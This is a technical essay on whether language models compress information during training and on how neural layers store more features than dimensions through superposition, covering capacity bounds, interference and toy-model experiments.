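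Model size also affects compression, but not in the same way across model families. The OLMo 2 32B model behaves like the 7B model, while the 1B model completes the first phase, then oscillates and drifts slowly away from the bound. SmolLM2 1.7B, which trained on 11 trillion tokens, also fails to approach the bound. In the older Pythia family, the 1.4B model compresses, while the 6.9B model is still expanding late in training. The Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, 7.5% of OLMo 2's total. Conklin and colleagues therefore propose that a model needs enough parameters for the amount of data, and that the larger Pythia model needed more training. This would explain all these cases, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and nobody has tested it by varying model size and data separately.

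They also compared measurements of 47 finished open-weight models with their average scores on six benchmarks. The correlations are rank correlations, which compare the order of the models on each measure.

| Measure | Correlation with average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Complexity | −0.38 |
| Expressivity | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Optimality | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

The first three rows use single-token labels. Preference information is the mutual information between a model's activations and a label for whether human raters preferred or rejected a response. It is the best predictor of the four, but raters often preferred the more correct answer, so models that represent correctness well should do well on both measures. Preference information predicts scores on IFEval (0.39), a test of following precise instructions, but optimality does not (0.07).

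All of these results are correlations. The 47 models come from six families, and models in a family tend to share data and methods, so they are not 47 independent cases. Better training data could raise both optimality and benchmark scores without either affecting the other. *Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization* offers more direct evidence. Its algorithm switches between memorising and compressing during training. On GPT-2, a small early language model, it halved a measure of entropy in the representations and improved the cross-entropy by 4.8%. Deliberate compression can therefore help a small model, but this doesn't explain why the models in the table differ.

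### How close to optimal?

The line where complexity equals expressivity is generally a looser bound than the true one, as Conklin and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. If each prediction in the four-context example held only 90% of the time, merging the contexts that mean the same would still keep all the useful information and nothing else, so no simpler representation could be as expressive. The merged representation would have one bit of complexity but only 0.53 bits of expressivity, because the next word would be partly unpredictable. This optimal representation would therefore have an "optimality" of only 0.53.

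The ratio also tends to be higher for representations that keep little information. The true bound flattens as complexity grows, so of two representations that both lie on it, the one that discards more of the useful information usually has the higher ratio. A rising ratio can therefore mean that a model is compressing better, or only that it is keeping less information.

Conklin and colleagues could compute the true bound only for vocabularies of up to about 50,000 tokens. For the largest of these, the bound levels off at a normalised value of 0.7, and no finished model has a token complexity above 0.15. They infer from this that the models are in the region where the bound is straight. In the noisy example, though, the true bound falls below the line long before it levels off.

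On its own, a loose bound would make models look worse than they are, because the true bound would lie between the model and the line. The short labels create a more serious problem. Expressivity can't exceed complexity if the representation depends only on X, but when X is just the current token, the activation vector also depends on earlier tokens. A vector that held only a good guess at the next token could easily carry more information about that token than about the current one. With short labels, the line is therefore not a strict limit, and being close to it doesn't show that a model is near-optimal.

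Step 2 of the method also discards the length of every vector. Conklin and colleagues cite work suggesting that length mostly reflects how common a word is. But length changed the label in Black and colleagues' cougar example, so it can carry meaning in at least some networks.

### The earlier dispute

Researchers were arguing about the compression phase long before anyone looked for it in language models. The strongest criticism came from Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*. They repeated Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's experiment, in which a network with layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons sorts 4,096 input patterns into two classes. The compression phase appeared again when the neurons used the tanh function, whose output flattens out near −1 and 1. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, the compression phase disappeared, and information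 about the input only rose.

A single neuron can explain the difference between tanh and ReLU. As a tanh neuron's input weight grows from a small value, its outputs spread over more bins and the estimate of mutual information rises. Once the weight is very large, nearly all outputs fall into the bins at the two ends, and the neuron's bin carries only about one bit. With ReLU, half the outputs are zero, but the other half keep spreading out as the weight grows. The drop in estimated information therefore comes from the shape of tanh combined with the binning, which is not part of the network.

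Saxe and colleagues also found that some linear networks generalised well without compressing, while tanh networks trained on too little data compressed but still overfitted. Compression also occurred when each update used the whole training set, so it did not depend on the randomness of training, which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had proposed as its cause. When 70 of 100 inputs were pure noise, a network lost information about those 70 while it was learning from the other 30, not in a later phase.

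*Information Bottleneck* (2021) quotes a response that the critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". This objection doesn't apply to their linear networks, for which they calculated the mutual information exactly, given an assumed amount of noise. But they were wrong if they thought only functions like tanh produce compression. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell used improved estimators in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) and observed compression with other functions too. The amount varied a lot with the random starting weights, and only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalisation.

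Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that the binned estimates of mutual information in earlier experiments had been tracking how activation vectors cluster. A network without internal noise almost always gives different inputs different activation vectors, if only in a distant decimal place, so each vector identifies its input. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, the true mutual information is therefore 12 bits throughout training, and any change in the estimate is an error. Goldfeld and colleagues then added a little noise to every neuron, which made the mutual information meaningful and barely affected accuracy. It now fell whenever vectors for inputs of the same class clustered together. When they constrained the weights to prevent tight clusters, compression disappeared and the network generalised slightly better.

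In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) cite a meta-analysis which found that the choice of estimator still strongly affects mutual-information results. They avoided mutual information and instead measured how well a simple decoder can rebuild a layer's input from its output. In nine image classifiers, the difference between trained and random weights followed no uniform pattern. How much a layer lost depended more consistently on how many dimensions its input occupied relative to the layer's width.

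### What the new results settle

The tanh artefact can't explain the pattern in OLMo 2, whose neurons don't use tanh. The estimator also ignores vector lengths and doesn't bin neurons individually, so neurons stuck at the ends of their range would not produce the effect in the same way.

Goldfeld's objection still applies. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, with probability one, a transformer gives different prompts different activation vectors. An exact vector therefore identifies the whole prompt, including its last token, so the true mutual information between token and vector can't fall during training. The estimate can fall because it is based on comparing vectors with only 100 reference points, which blurs small differences between them. When it falls, the vectors for different tokens point in less clearly different directions. This is a real and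 possibly important change in the model, but the vectors still contain the information. Conklin and colleagues state that they estimate entropy relative to a sample of data, not the true entropy of the model's representations.

The experiments did not vary the training procedure, so they don't show why compression happens. They did find a correlation between compression and generalisation. Saxe's counterexamples don't contradict this, because they show only that compression is neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation.

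As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a reply to the paper or a replication. The best independent check came out earlier and used a different measure. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) calculated the effective rank of the last layer's activation vectors, which is roughly the number of directions they spread over. Vectors that vary equally along 50 directions, for example, have an effective rank of 50. In the OLMo 2 and Pythia models, effective rank dropped sharply at the start of training, rose two- to threefold, then fell again. *Logic Before Language* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in other models.

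So the two phases don't depend on Conklin's estimator. The role of model size may depend on it, because Li and colleagues found the phases even in models with fewer than a billion parameters. They also tested whether removing the directions with little variation would hurt performance. When they removed the ten directions with the most variation from OLMo 2 7B, its accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, fell from 97.0% to 96.6%. When they kept only those ten, it fell to 15.5%. The model still relied on information in the directions that contribute least to the effective rank.

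Models also retain a lot that their immediate task doesn't require. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed three vision-language models pictures of simple objects and asked whether a certain object was present. The answer was one word, but linear classifiers could read the colours and number of the other objects from the residual stream with near-perfect accuracy. A strict bottleneck whose target was that one word would have removed these details. However, a user might ask about the other objects next, and Fedzechkina and colleagues point out that the right target is unclear for a model that has to handle any follow-up question. Conklin's labels extend only four tokens ahead, so they don't distinguish useless information from information that becomes useful later.

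### From discarding information to sharing neurons

Even a perfect information bottleneck does not necessarily produce polysemantic neurons, and neither does a shortage of bits in the weights. In the example with four contexts, the best representation keeps only the distinction between noun and participle, and a layer with two neurons can represent that without overlap.

Discarding information can make features less likely to overlap, because a layer that drops more distinctions has fewer features to represent. *Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization* reports that its compression phases improved the separation between representations by 97% in a test of whether new learning overwrites old.

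The estimator cannot detect whether features share neurons. If every feature in a layer has its own neuron, rotating all the activation vectors together can spread each feature across every neuron, but the angles between the vectors stay the same. Since the reference points are random, the estimate also stays the same on average. A layer of monosemantic neurons and a layer of polysemantic ones can therefore have equal complexity and expressivity.

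Conklin and colleagues study models at this level because, in their view, a large distributed system is hard to understand from its parts alone. They contrast their approach with mechanistic interpretability, which in their description often tries to match each input feature exactly to its own part of the model, with nothing lost. Their results therefore leave open whether the features that a model keeps outnumber its neurons, and how often those features occur together.

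## How a layer can hold more features than it has neurons

Compression leads to overlapping codes only if a layer has more useful features than dimensions and few of those features are present at once. The readout must also tolerate some error, because a linear readout can't exactly recover more features than the layer has dimensions. The number of features that fit depends mostly on the readout and on whether it has to work for every input or only for nearly all of them.

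### Signal and interference

A linear readout estimates a feature with a weighted sum of the entries of the activation vector h. If v₁ is the list of weights for feature 1, this estimate is the dot product v₁·h. Since h is a sum of feature directions, the estimate splits into parts:

v₁·h = (v₁·w₁)f₁ + (v₁·w₂)f₂ + (v₁·w₃)f₃ + …

The first term is the signal and the rest is interference. Any noise in h adds a further term.

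Interference depends on how much a readout overlaps with the other features' directions, not directly on how much the directions overlap with each other. In the earlier example, the directions (2, 0, 1) for "the text is French" and (0, 1, 1) for "the text is a question" overlap, but the readouts (½, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) recover both features exactly. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) give an extreme example in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. They add one long vector to every feature direction and another, nearly perpendicular to it, to every readout. All the feature directions then point almost the same way, and each readout is nearly perpendicular to its own feature's direction, but the readouts still work.

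Readouts can no longer remove all interference when features outnumber dimensions. To do so, each readout would have to give 1 for its own feature's direction and 0 for every other feature's. With d features, that requires d linearly independent directions, and a layer of width m has at most m.

### Two features in one dimension

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, work through the smallest case. A single number h has to represent two features, each of which is present (1) with probability p and absent (0) otherwise, independently of the other. Give them opposite directions, so that h = f₁ − f₂, and read the first as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). With p = 0.05:

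| Features present | Probability | h | Readout | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9025 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Only the first | 0.0475 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Only the second | 0.0475 | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0.0025 | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

The average squared error is 2p² = 0.005. Giving the dimension to the first feature alone and always reading the second as absent raises the error to p = 0.05, ten times as much. Always guessing the second feature's average value instead of zero lowers this only to 0.0475.

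Suppose two independent features are each active with probability p. The error from dropping one is proportional to p, while the error from having them share a neuron is proportional to p², so the error from sharing falls faster as features become rarer. Sharing gives less error than dropping a feature when p is below 1/2, or below 1/3 if the model outputs the dropped feature's average value. If the two features never occur together, sharing causes no error at any p.

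The result also depends on the ReLU. R² measures the share of a feature's variance that a readout accounts for. It is 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 0.95, for the ReLU readout, but only 0.5 for the best linear readout, however rare the features are. The best linear estimate of the first feature is 0.05 + h/2, which gives 0.55 when only that feature is present and −0.45 when only the other one is. With the best linear readouts, the total squared error for both features is 0.0475, the same as from dropping one feature and guessing its average.

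Sharing neurons does not help a linear readout when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. For d features, each with variance σ², the total squared error of a linear readout from m dimensions is at least σ²(d − m). A layer can reach that minimum without any overlap by storing m features exactly and dropping the others. By this measure, overlap helps only if the readout is nonlinear. A low score from a linear readout therefore does not show that a feature is absent from the layer.

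### Three features in two dimensions

Three features can have directions of length 1 in a plane, at 120° to each other, so that the dot product of any two directions is −½. The readout for each feature takes the dot product of the layer's activation vector with that feature's direction, then applies a ReLU. If only one feature is present, with strength t > 0, the three dot products are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, so the readouts match the features' strengths exactly.

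If two features are present with strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so the readout recovers the right features but at half their strength. If all three are equally strong, their directions cancel and h is zero, the same as when nothing is present, so no readout can distinguish these two inputs.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours, using the three directions for red, green and blue. A dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) has the same vector as a salmon pink with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3), because the pink is the dark red plus equal amounts of all three primaries, which cancel out. But if no more than two primaries occur together, each vector matches only one colour. A procedure that searched for a combination of at most two directions would therefore recover the full strength of two features of strength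 1. The ReLU readout returns half their strength because it calculates each feature separately.

### How much overlap is unavoidable

For d feature directions of length 1 in m dimensions,

Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)² ≥ d(d − m)/m

where the sum runs over all i ≠ j and so counts every pair twice. To see why, put all the dot products into a d × d matrix. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to d. At most m of them can differ from zero, because the directions occupy only m dimensions. The squares of all the entries add up to the same total as the squares of the eigenvalues, and this total is smallest when m eigenvalues are equal to d/m each, which gives d²/m. Subtracting the d ones on the diagonal leaves d(d − m)/m.

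Five directions in a plane, arranged as a regular pentagon, reach the bound, which for them is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. Each direction has a dot product of 0.309 with its two neighbours, at 72°, and −0.809 with the other two, at 144°. The squares of these four dot products add up to 1.5, so the total for all five directions is 7.5, the smallest possible.

The largest overlap can't be smaller than the average one, which leads to the Welch bound:

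max |wᵢ·wⱼ| ≥ √((d − m)/(m(d − 1)))

The three directions at 120° meet the bound exactly, since their largest overlap and the bound are both ½. The pentagon doesn't, because its largest overlap is 0.81 and the bound is 0.61. When features greatly outnumber dimensions, the bound is close to 1/√m, which is about 0.016 for a layer with 4,096 dimensions. The unavoidable overlap between any two features in a wide layer can therefore be very small.

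The total overlap matters most for a linear readout that uses the features' own directions. With uncorrelated features of variance σ², the total squared error of this readout is at least σ²d(d − m)/m. One line in the survey by Shi and colleagues gives σ²(d − m)/m, but the missing factor d is needed, as the pentagon example shows. The pentagon's error is 7.5σ² with this readout and 3σ² with the best linear one. The ratio is 2.5, or d/m, which matches the next line of the survey.

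Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) prove in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* that the total-overlap bound also applies when the readouts differ from the feature directions, as long as each readout returns its own feature at full strength. Without this condition, shrinking the readouts would make interference look small. For example, if we take the three directions at 120° and shrink one readout to a tenth of its length and the other two to a twentieth, the largest interference drops from ½ to 1/20, but each readout's signal shrinks by the same factor as its interference.

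A code that meets the bound isn't necessarily a good one. When Borobia and colleagues paired random directions with the best linear readout, the average squared interference was within 0.05% of the minimum for every shape of code they tried. Or suppose four features share a plane, two with the direction (1, 0) and two with (0, 1). Their total overlap is 4, the minimum for four features in two dimensions, but no readout can distinguish the two features on the same axis.

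### Nearly perpendicular directions

A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions that are exactly perpendicular to each other, but for many more that are nearly perpendicular. An easy way to find them is to choose directions at random, setting each entry to 1/√m or −1/√m by a coin flip. The dot product of two such directions is the average of m random signs, which is typically about 1/√m in size. The chance that its size exceeds some limit μ is at most 2e^(−mμ²/2). With d directions there are about d²/2 pairs, so every pair is likely to stay within the limit if d is below roughly e^(mμ²/4). For a fixed μ, the number of directions can therefore grow exponentially with the layer's width m.

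The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, from 1984, leads to the same conclusion. By this lemma, any N points can be mapped into a space with on the order of (log N)/ε² dimensions while every distance between them changes by at most a fraction ε. Applying the mapping to N perpendicular vectors gives N nearly perpendicular vectors in that space.

This exponential growth guarantees many extra directions only when the layer is wide enough for the overlap allowed. In 4,096 dimensions, the random construction guarantees about 28,000 directions with overlaps below 0.1, and about 6 × 10¹⁷ with overlaps below 0.2. In 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model's residual stream, it guarantees only about seven with overlaps below 0.1, far fewer than the 768 that can be exactly perpendicular. Upper limits aren't much more informative. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025), which describes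 estimates of this kind as quite useless, uses an argument from areas on a sphere to show that 768 dimensions can hold at most about 10¹⁰⁰ directions with overlaps below 0.1.

Elhage and colleagues cite nearly perpendicular directions as one reason to find superposition plausible. But small overlaps between pairs of directions don't guarantee that individual features can be recovered from a sum of many. If k features of strength 1 are present and no two directions overlap by more than μ, the interference can be as large as kμ. With 20 features and overlaps of up to 0.1, the interference can reach 2, twice the strength of a single feature. It is usually much smaller, because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. For random directions in m dimensions, the typical interference is about √(k/m), or 0.07 for 20 features in 4,096 dimensions.

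### How wide the layer must be

Published estimates of a layer's capacity differ so much because some are based on the largest possible interference and others on the typical interference. Garg and colleagues consider the largest, asking how wide a layer must be for a single linear readout to recover every feature with an error below ε, on every input with at most k features present, each with a strength between −1 and 1.

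A sufficient condition is that all overlaps are below ε/k, since k of them then add up to less than ε. Random directions achieve this at a width of order k² log d / ε². Garg and colleagues also prove that no choice of directions and readouts can do much better, because for a fixed ε the width must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(d/k). (In their paper, m is the number of features and d the number of neurons.)

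The proof first supposes that the layer is narrower than this. According to a theorem by Noga Alon, a matrix with ones on its diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank, which a narrow layer can't provide. This applies to any group of d/(4k + 1) features, so every such group contains a pair in which one feature changes the other's reading by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then shows that there are enough of these pairs for some feature to have at least 2k others interfering with it. At least k of these push its reading in the same direction, so an input with exactly k of those features produces an error above ε.

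Adding a bias and a ReLU doesn't remove the k², even if the readout only has to tell whether each feature is present. A ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so if the weighted sum is at least as high for some input without the feature as for some input with it, the same is true after the ReLU, and no threshold can separate the two inputs. In the two-feature example, the ReLU improved R² by setting negative readings to zero, but a threshold of ½ on h would have detected the first feature in exactly the same cases.

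Suppose a layer has to represent 10,000 features, with 20 present at a time, and an error of ½ is acceptable because it still separates present from absent. Garg and colleagues' formula requires about 74,000 dimensions for a 99% chance that randomly chosen directions work for every input. That is more than seven times the number of neurons needed to give each feature its own, so a guarantee of this kind can't explain superposition at this size.

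But most inputs are much easier than the worst one. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example with 50 features in 25 dimensions, where any two directions have an overlap of 1/7 or −1/7. With three features present, an absent feature's reading is at most 3/7 and a present one's is at least 5/7, so a threshold between them always works. With four, both limits are 4/7, and some inputs fail. Yet they also show an input with six features present where a threshold of 6/7 picks out exactly the right ones. They prove that a ReLU readout can handle about √m features at once in the worst case, but on the order of m/log d if the features present are random and the directions are evenly spread.

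Two other papers calculate the width for typical inputs. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, assumes random directions and a set of features that doesn't depend on them. A linear readout then has an error below ε on every feature, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2d/δ)

For 20 out of 10,000 features, with ε = ½ and δ = 0.01, this is about 2,300 dimensions. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, find the point at which a linear readout with the best threshold goes from almost always failing to almost always getting every feature right:

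m = k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(d − k)))²

This is about 900 in the same example, although the formula is exact only in the limit of large k and d. The k² comes back if an adversary sees the directions and then picks features that all interfere with the same readout in the same way. The features in a text aren't picked this way, but they aren't a random sample either, because features that belong to the same topic tend to occur together. If their directions overlap, 900 is too optimistic.

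A layer with 900 dimensions would score badly on R². For uncorrelated features, the best linear readout can average at most m/d, the number of dimensions divided by the number of features, which is 0.09 here. Each feature is present on only 0.2% of inputs, so it has very little variance, and the small errors on the other 99.8% add up to a large total by comparison. A threshold removes those errors, so detection can still be nearly perfect.

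Compressed sensing, a field of mathematics that dates from the mid-2000s, does better with a more elaborate readout. Among all the feature strengths that would produce the observed activation vector, it selects those with the smallest total absolute value, which favours solutions with few features. The method exactly recovers every input with at most k features, at a width of order k log(d/k), provided that sums of a few feature directions have about the length they would have if the directions were perpendicular. Random directions normally meet this condition. For typical inputs with no negative strengths and no noise, Li and colleagues cite a width of about 2k ln(d/k), or roughly 250 in the example.

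| Readout | Inputs it must handle | Width grows as | 20 of 10,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | All | k² log d | 74,000 |
| Linear with a threshold | Nearly all | k log d | 900 |
| Sparse optimisation (compressed sensing) | Nearly all | k log(d/k) | 250 |

The first number is sufficient but perhaps not necessary, while the other two estimate where the method starts to work.

It isn't obvious which row applies to a language model. A ReLU neuron in the next layer is a linear readout with a threshold, as in the second row. Sparse optimisation usually takes many steps, but Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out an algorithm of this type, and infers that they could represent features too densely for a linear readout to recover. This doesn't show that they do. Using sparse optimisation from outside the model would also require knowing the feature directions, which are usually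 unknown in a trained network.

The claim that a layer can hold exponentially many features also depends on how k changes as d grows. If k stays the same, the width has to grow only with the logarithm of d. But if each new feature has the same chance p of being present as the old ones, then k = pd, and the compressed-sensing width becomes 2pd ln(1/p). The number of features a layer can hold is then only proportional to its width, at about 40 features per dimension when p = 0.002.

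### Bits and precision

Listing which 20 of 10,000 features are present takes about 205 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose them. Recording their strengths would take more. A layer with 900 dimensions and 16 bits per number has 14,400 bits, and 13 of those numbers would be enough for the list. Most of the width is needed to keep the readout simple rather than to store the list.

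If precision were unlimited, a layer's width wouldn't limit how much it could store, because a single number with enough digits could hold any amount of information. According to Shi and colleagues, m entries can carry at most m log₂(1 + 2R/δ) bits if each entry lies between −R and R and values closer together than δ are indistinguishable. With R = 1 and δ = 0.1, that is about 4.4 bits per entry, so 205 bits need at least 47 dimensions.

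Codes that approach this limit tend to be fragile. A layer could store the index numbers of the 20 features that are present, but Vompa points out that a small error in such a code can turn one feature into an unrelated one. When the vector is a sum of feature directions, a small error changes each feature's reading only slightly.

Li and colleagues describe a code that, with unlimited precision, can store any 20 of 10,000 features in 40 numbers and read them without error. The features are numbered from 1 to 10,000. If only feature 3 is present, the code stores −6 and 9, the coefficients from (y − 3)² = y² − 6y + 9. To check for feature i, the readout calculates i² − 6i + 9, which is 0 for feature 3 and at least 1 for any other. This is a linear readout with a threshold, since the stored numbers enter only through a weighted sum. For several features, the code multiplies their squared terms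 together before expanding, which gives two stored numbers per feature. Garg and colleagues' lower bound doesn't apply, because the code for several features is not the sum of their separate codes. But some of the 40 numbers can be as large as 10¹⁶⁰, and rounding them to ordinary computer precision can hide the difference between a present feature and an absent one.

Noise and interference both add error to each reading, so more noise leaves less room for interference. With random directions, 20 features of strength 1 in 2,000 dimensions cause interference with a variance of about 20/2,000 = 0.01 in each reading. If noise adds another 0.01, the readout is about as unreliable as it would be in a noiseless layer with 1,000 dimensions.

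## When training makes features share dimensions

The fact that overlapping codes can work doesn't show that training produces them. This is hard to check in a language model because nobody has a list of its features. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained very small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen, so they could see which features each network stored and which overlapped.

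### The model and what goes in by hand

Each input is a list f of d numbers, one per feature. A feature is present with probability p, in which case its strength is a random number between 0 and 1, and otherwise it is zero. The network maps this list to a layer of width m, which is smaller than d, and then tries to reconstruct the list:

h = Wf

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions w₁ to w_d. Multiplying by Wᵀ reads each feature along its own direction, and b adds a constant offset, or bias, to each reading. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the average of

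L = Σ Iᵢ(fᵢ − f′ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ determines how much an error in feature i counts. For comparison, Elhage and colleagues also trained a linear version without the ReLU.

The researchers build most of the conditions that make sharing worthwhile into this set-up. They choose the features, how rare they are, how much each one matters and how far they outnumber the dimensions. They have reasons for these choices; a feature for Martin Luther King, for example, would be rare because most tokens in a text don't refer to him. But the task also rewards the network for storing every feature, whereas a language model's loss falls only if a feature helps to predict text. The experiments can show that ordinary training produces overlapping codes under these conditions, but not that language models meet them. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

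### Benefit against interference

If the features are uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal variance, the loss of the linear version is proportional to

Σ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where the second sum runs over all i ≠ j. The first sum is the cost of not storing features. A feature adds Iᵢ to it if its direction has length 0, and nothing if its direction has length 1. The second sum is the cost of interference.

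Suppose two features of importance 1 have to fit into one dimension, with directions a and b. The loss then simplifies to 1 + (1 − a² − b²)². This is never below 1, the loss from storing one feature and dropping the other. Sharing the dimension can at best match that loss, for instance with a² = b² = ½. If one feature is more important, storing only that one is strictly better. The linear network therefore never gains from representing more features than it has dimensions.

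The ReLU changes this. When exactly one feature is present, at strength 1, the loss summed over all choices of that feature is

Σ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(|wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ + bⱼ)²

Negative overlaps now cause no error, as in the earlier example with two features in opposite directions. A negative bias can also cancel small positive overlaps. The bias also lowers the readings of features that are present, but longer feature directions can compensate.

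Inputs with several features present still cause errors, so the balance depends on p. With five features and p = 0.5, 81% of inputs contain two or more features and 16% contain exactly one. With p = 0.05, about 2% contain two or more and 20% contain exactly one.

### Five features in two dimensions, twenty in five

In the smallest of these runs, five features of different importance had to fit into two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three, as a linear network would. At p = 0.2 it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At p = 0.1 it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have a positive overlap, which the ReLU alone can't remove.

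In a network with 20 features in five dimensions, where each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before, the less important features began sharing dimensions first. They formed opposite pairs, while the most important features each kept their own dimension. As p fell further, the important features began to share too, until every feature overlapped with others. A network with 80 features in 20 dimensions showed the same pattern.

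### Dropped, shared or dedicated

To map when each outcome occurs, Elhage and colleagues returned to two features in one dimension. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth of the first's to ten times as much, and p from 1 down to 0.01. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. Their phase diagram has three regions with sharp boundaries between them. In one the network drops the second feature, in another it stores both in opposite directions, and in the third it stores only the second.

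A short calculation shows where such a boundary comes from. Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second have importance I, which is at most 1. If the network drops the second feature and outputs its average value instead, the expected loss is I times that feature's variance, or I(p/3 − p²/4). If the features share the dimension, errors occur only when both are present. Each readout is then wrong by the smaller of the two strengths, whose square averages 1/6, so the expected loss is (1 + I)p²/6. Sharing is better when

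p < 4I/(2 + 5I)

For equally important features, p must be below 0.57. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, p must be below 0.16. At the boundary the two losses are equal, so a tiny change in p can make the best solution jump from a direction of length 0 to one of length 1.

This calculation compares only solutions chosen in advance, and others exist. According to Shi and colleagues, Tom McGrath did an exact calculation for the version without a bias, in a comment published with the original paper, and found another region in the phase diagram. When both features are frequent and important, they can share a direction, with a weight of about 0.71 each, and the network outputs their average for both. If both are always present, this gives an expected error of 1/12, compared with 1/3 for dropping one. With a bias, dropping one also gives 1/12, because the network can output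 that feature's average. The phase diagram therefore depends on details of the model as well as on sparsity and importance.

### Polygons and fractions of a dimension

In a larger experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave the network 30 dimensions and 400 features, all equally important and equally rare. A stored feature has a direction of length about 1, so the sum of the squared lengths is roughly the number of stored features. Dividing 30 by that sum gives the number of dimensions per feature. As p fell, this number stayed near 1/2 over a wide range instead of declining smoothly, because the features had formed opposite pairs.

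The same idea applies to a single feature. Its dimensionality is

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature with a dimension of its own has a dimensionality of 1, and a dropped feature has 0. Between these values, the features clustered at particular fractions, each of which corresponds to a regular shape:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Overlaps of one feature with the others | Dimensionality |
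|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −1/2 twice | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −1/3 three times | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 twice, −0.81 twice | 2/5 |

For the triangle, the sum is 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 3/2, so the dimensionality is 2/3. Once the number of stored features and their lengths are fixed, only interference can vary. The task then resembles the Thomson problem in physics, the problem of finding how electrons that repel each other arrange themselves on a sphere.

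Shapes can also combine. Elhage and colleagues observed five features in three dimensions splitting into a triangle and a pair. Each feature in the triangle had 2/3 of a dimension and each in the pair had 1/2, rather than all five having 3/5. The triangle uses two dimensions and the pair uses the third, at right angles to the triangle, so features in one shape don't interfere with those in the other. During training, individual features jumped from one fraction to another, and the loss dropped suddenly when they did.

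The regular shapes distort when the features are not identical. In a pentagon with p = 0.05, making one feature rarer let the others move towards it. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best solution switched to two opposite pairs that left out the rare feature. Training often got stuck in the worse arrangement, so the researchers trained each network several times and kept the run with the lowest loss.

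Elhage and colleagues suspect that these shapes are partly peculiar to their model. A newer experiment suggests that sharing doesn't depend on the shapes. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same kind of network on 10,000 equally important features, with an average of 50 present at a time. In narrow layers, training stored some features with directions of nearly equal length and dropped the rest, even though all the features were statistically identical. The number of stored features was always larger than the layer's width, and it rose as the layer became wider until every feature was stored.

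Guo and colleagues explain this by noting that dropping a feature adds the same amount to the loss at any width, while storing it adds less in a wider layer because the interference is weaker. They approximated this interference as random noise, without assuming that the features form polygons, and still predicted the number of stored features well. The width needed to fit all the features grows in proportion to k ln(d/k), as in compressed sensing. For k = 50 out of d = 10,000 features, this expression is about 265, but the actual width also depends on a constant factor. When some features are more frequent than others, training tends to store the frequent ones first, and storing all the features takes a wider layer.

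Sharing dimensions also makes a network more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. If many features each interfere slightly with the reading of another feature, small changes to all of them can add up to a large error. Elhage and colleagues found that this vulnerability more than tripled as features began to share dimensions, and that it closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

### Neurons with one feature and neurons with several

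None of these networks has neurons in the strict sense, because h, like a residual stream, has no privileged basis. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer, so that h = ReLU(Wf). They used five neurons and ten features, with each feature 0.75 times as important as the one before. Networks this small are hard to train well, so the researchers trained 1,000 for each value of p and kept the best.

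| p | Neurons with one feature | Other neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 5 | none |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 2 neurons for 3 features |
| 0.15 | 2 | 3 neurons for 5 features |
| 0.12 | 1 | 4 neurons for 6 features |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 5 neurons for 8 features |
| 0.04 or less | 0 | 5 neurons for 10 features |

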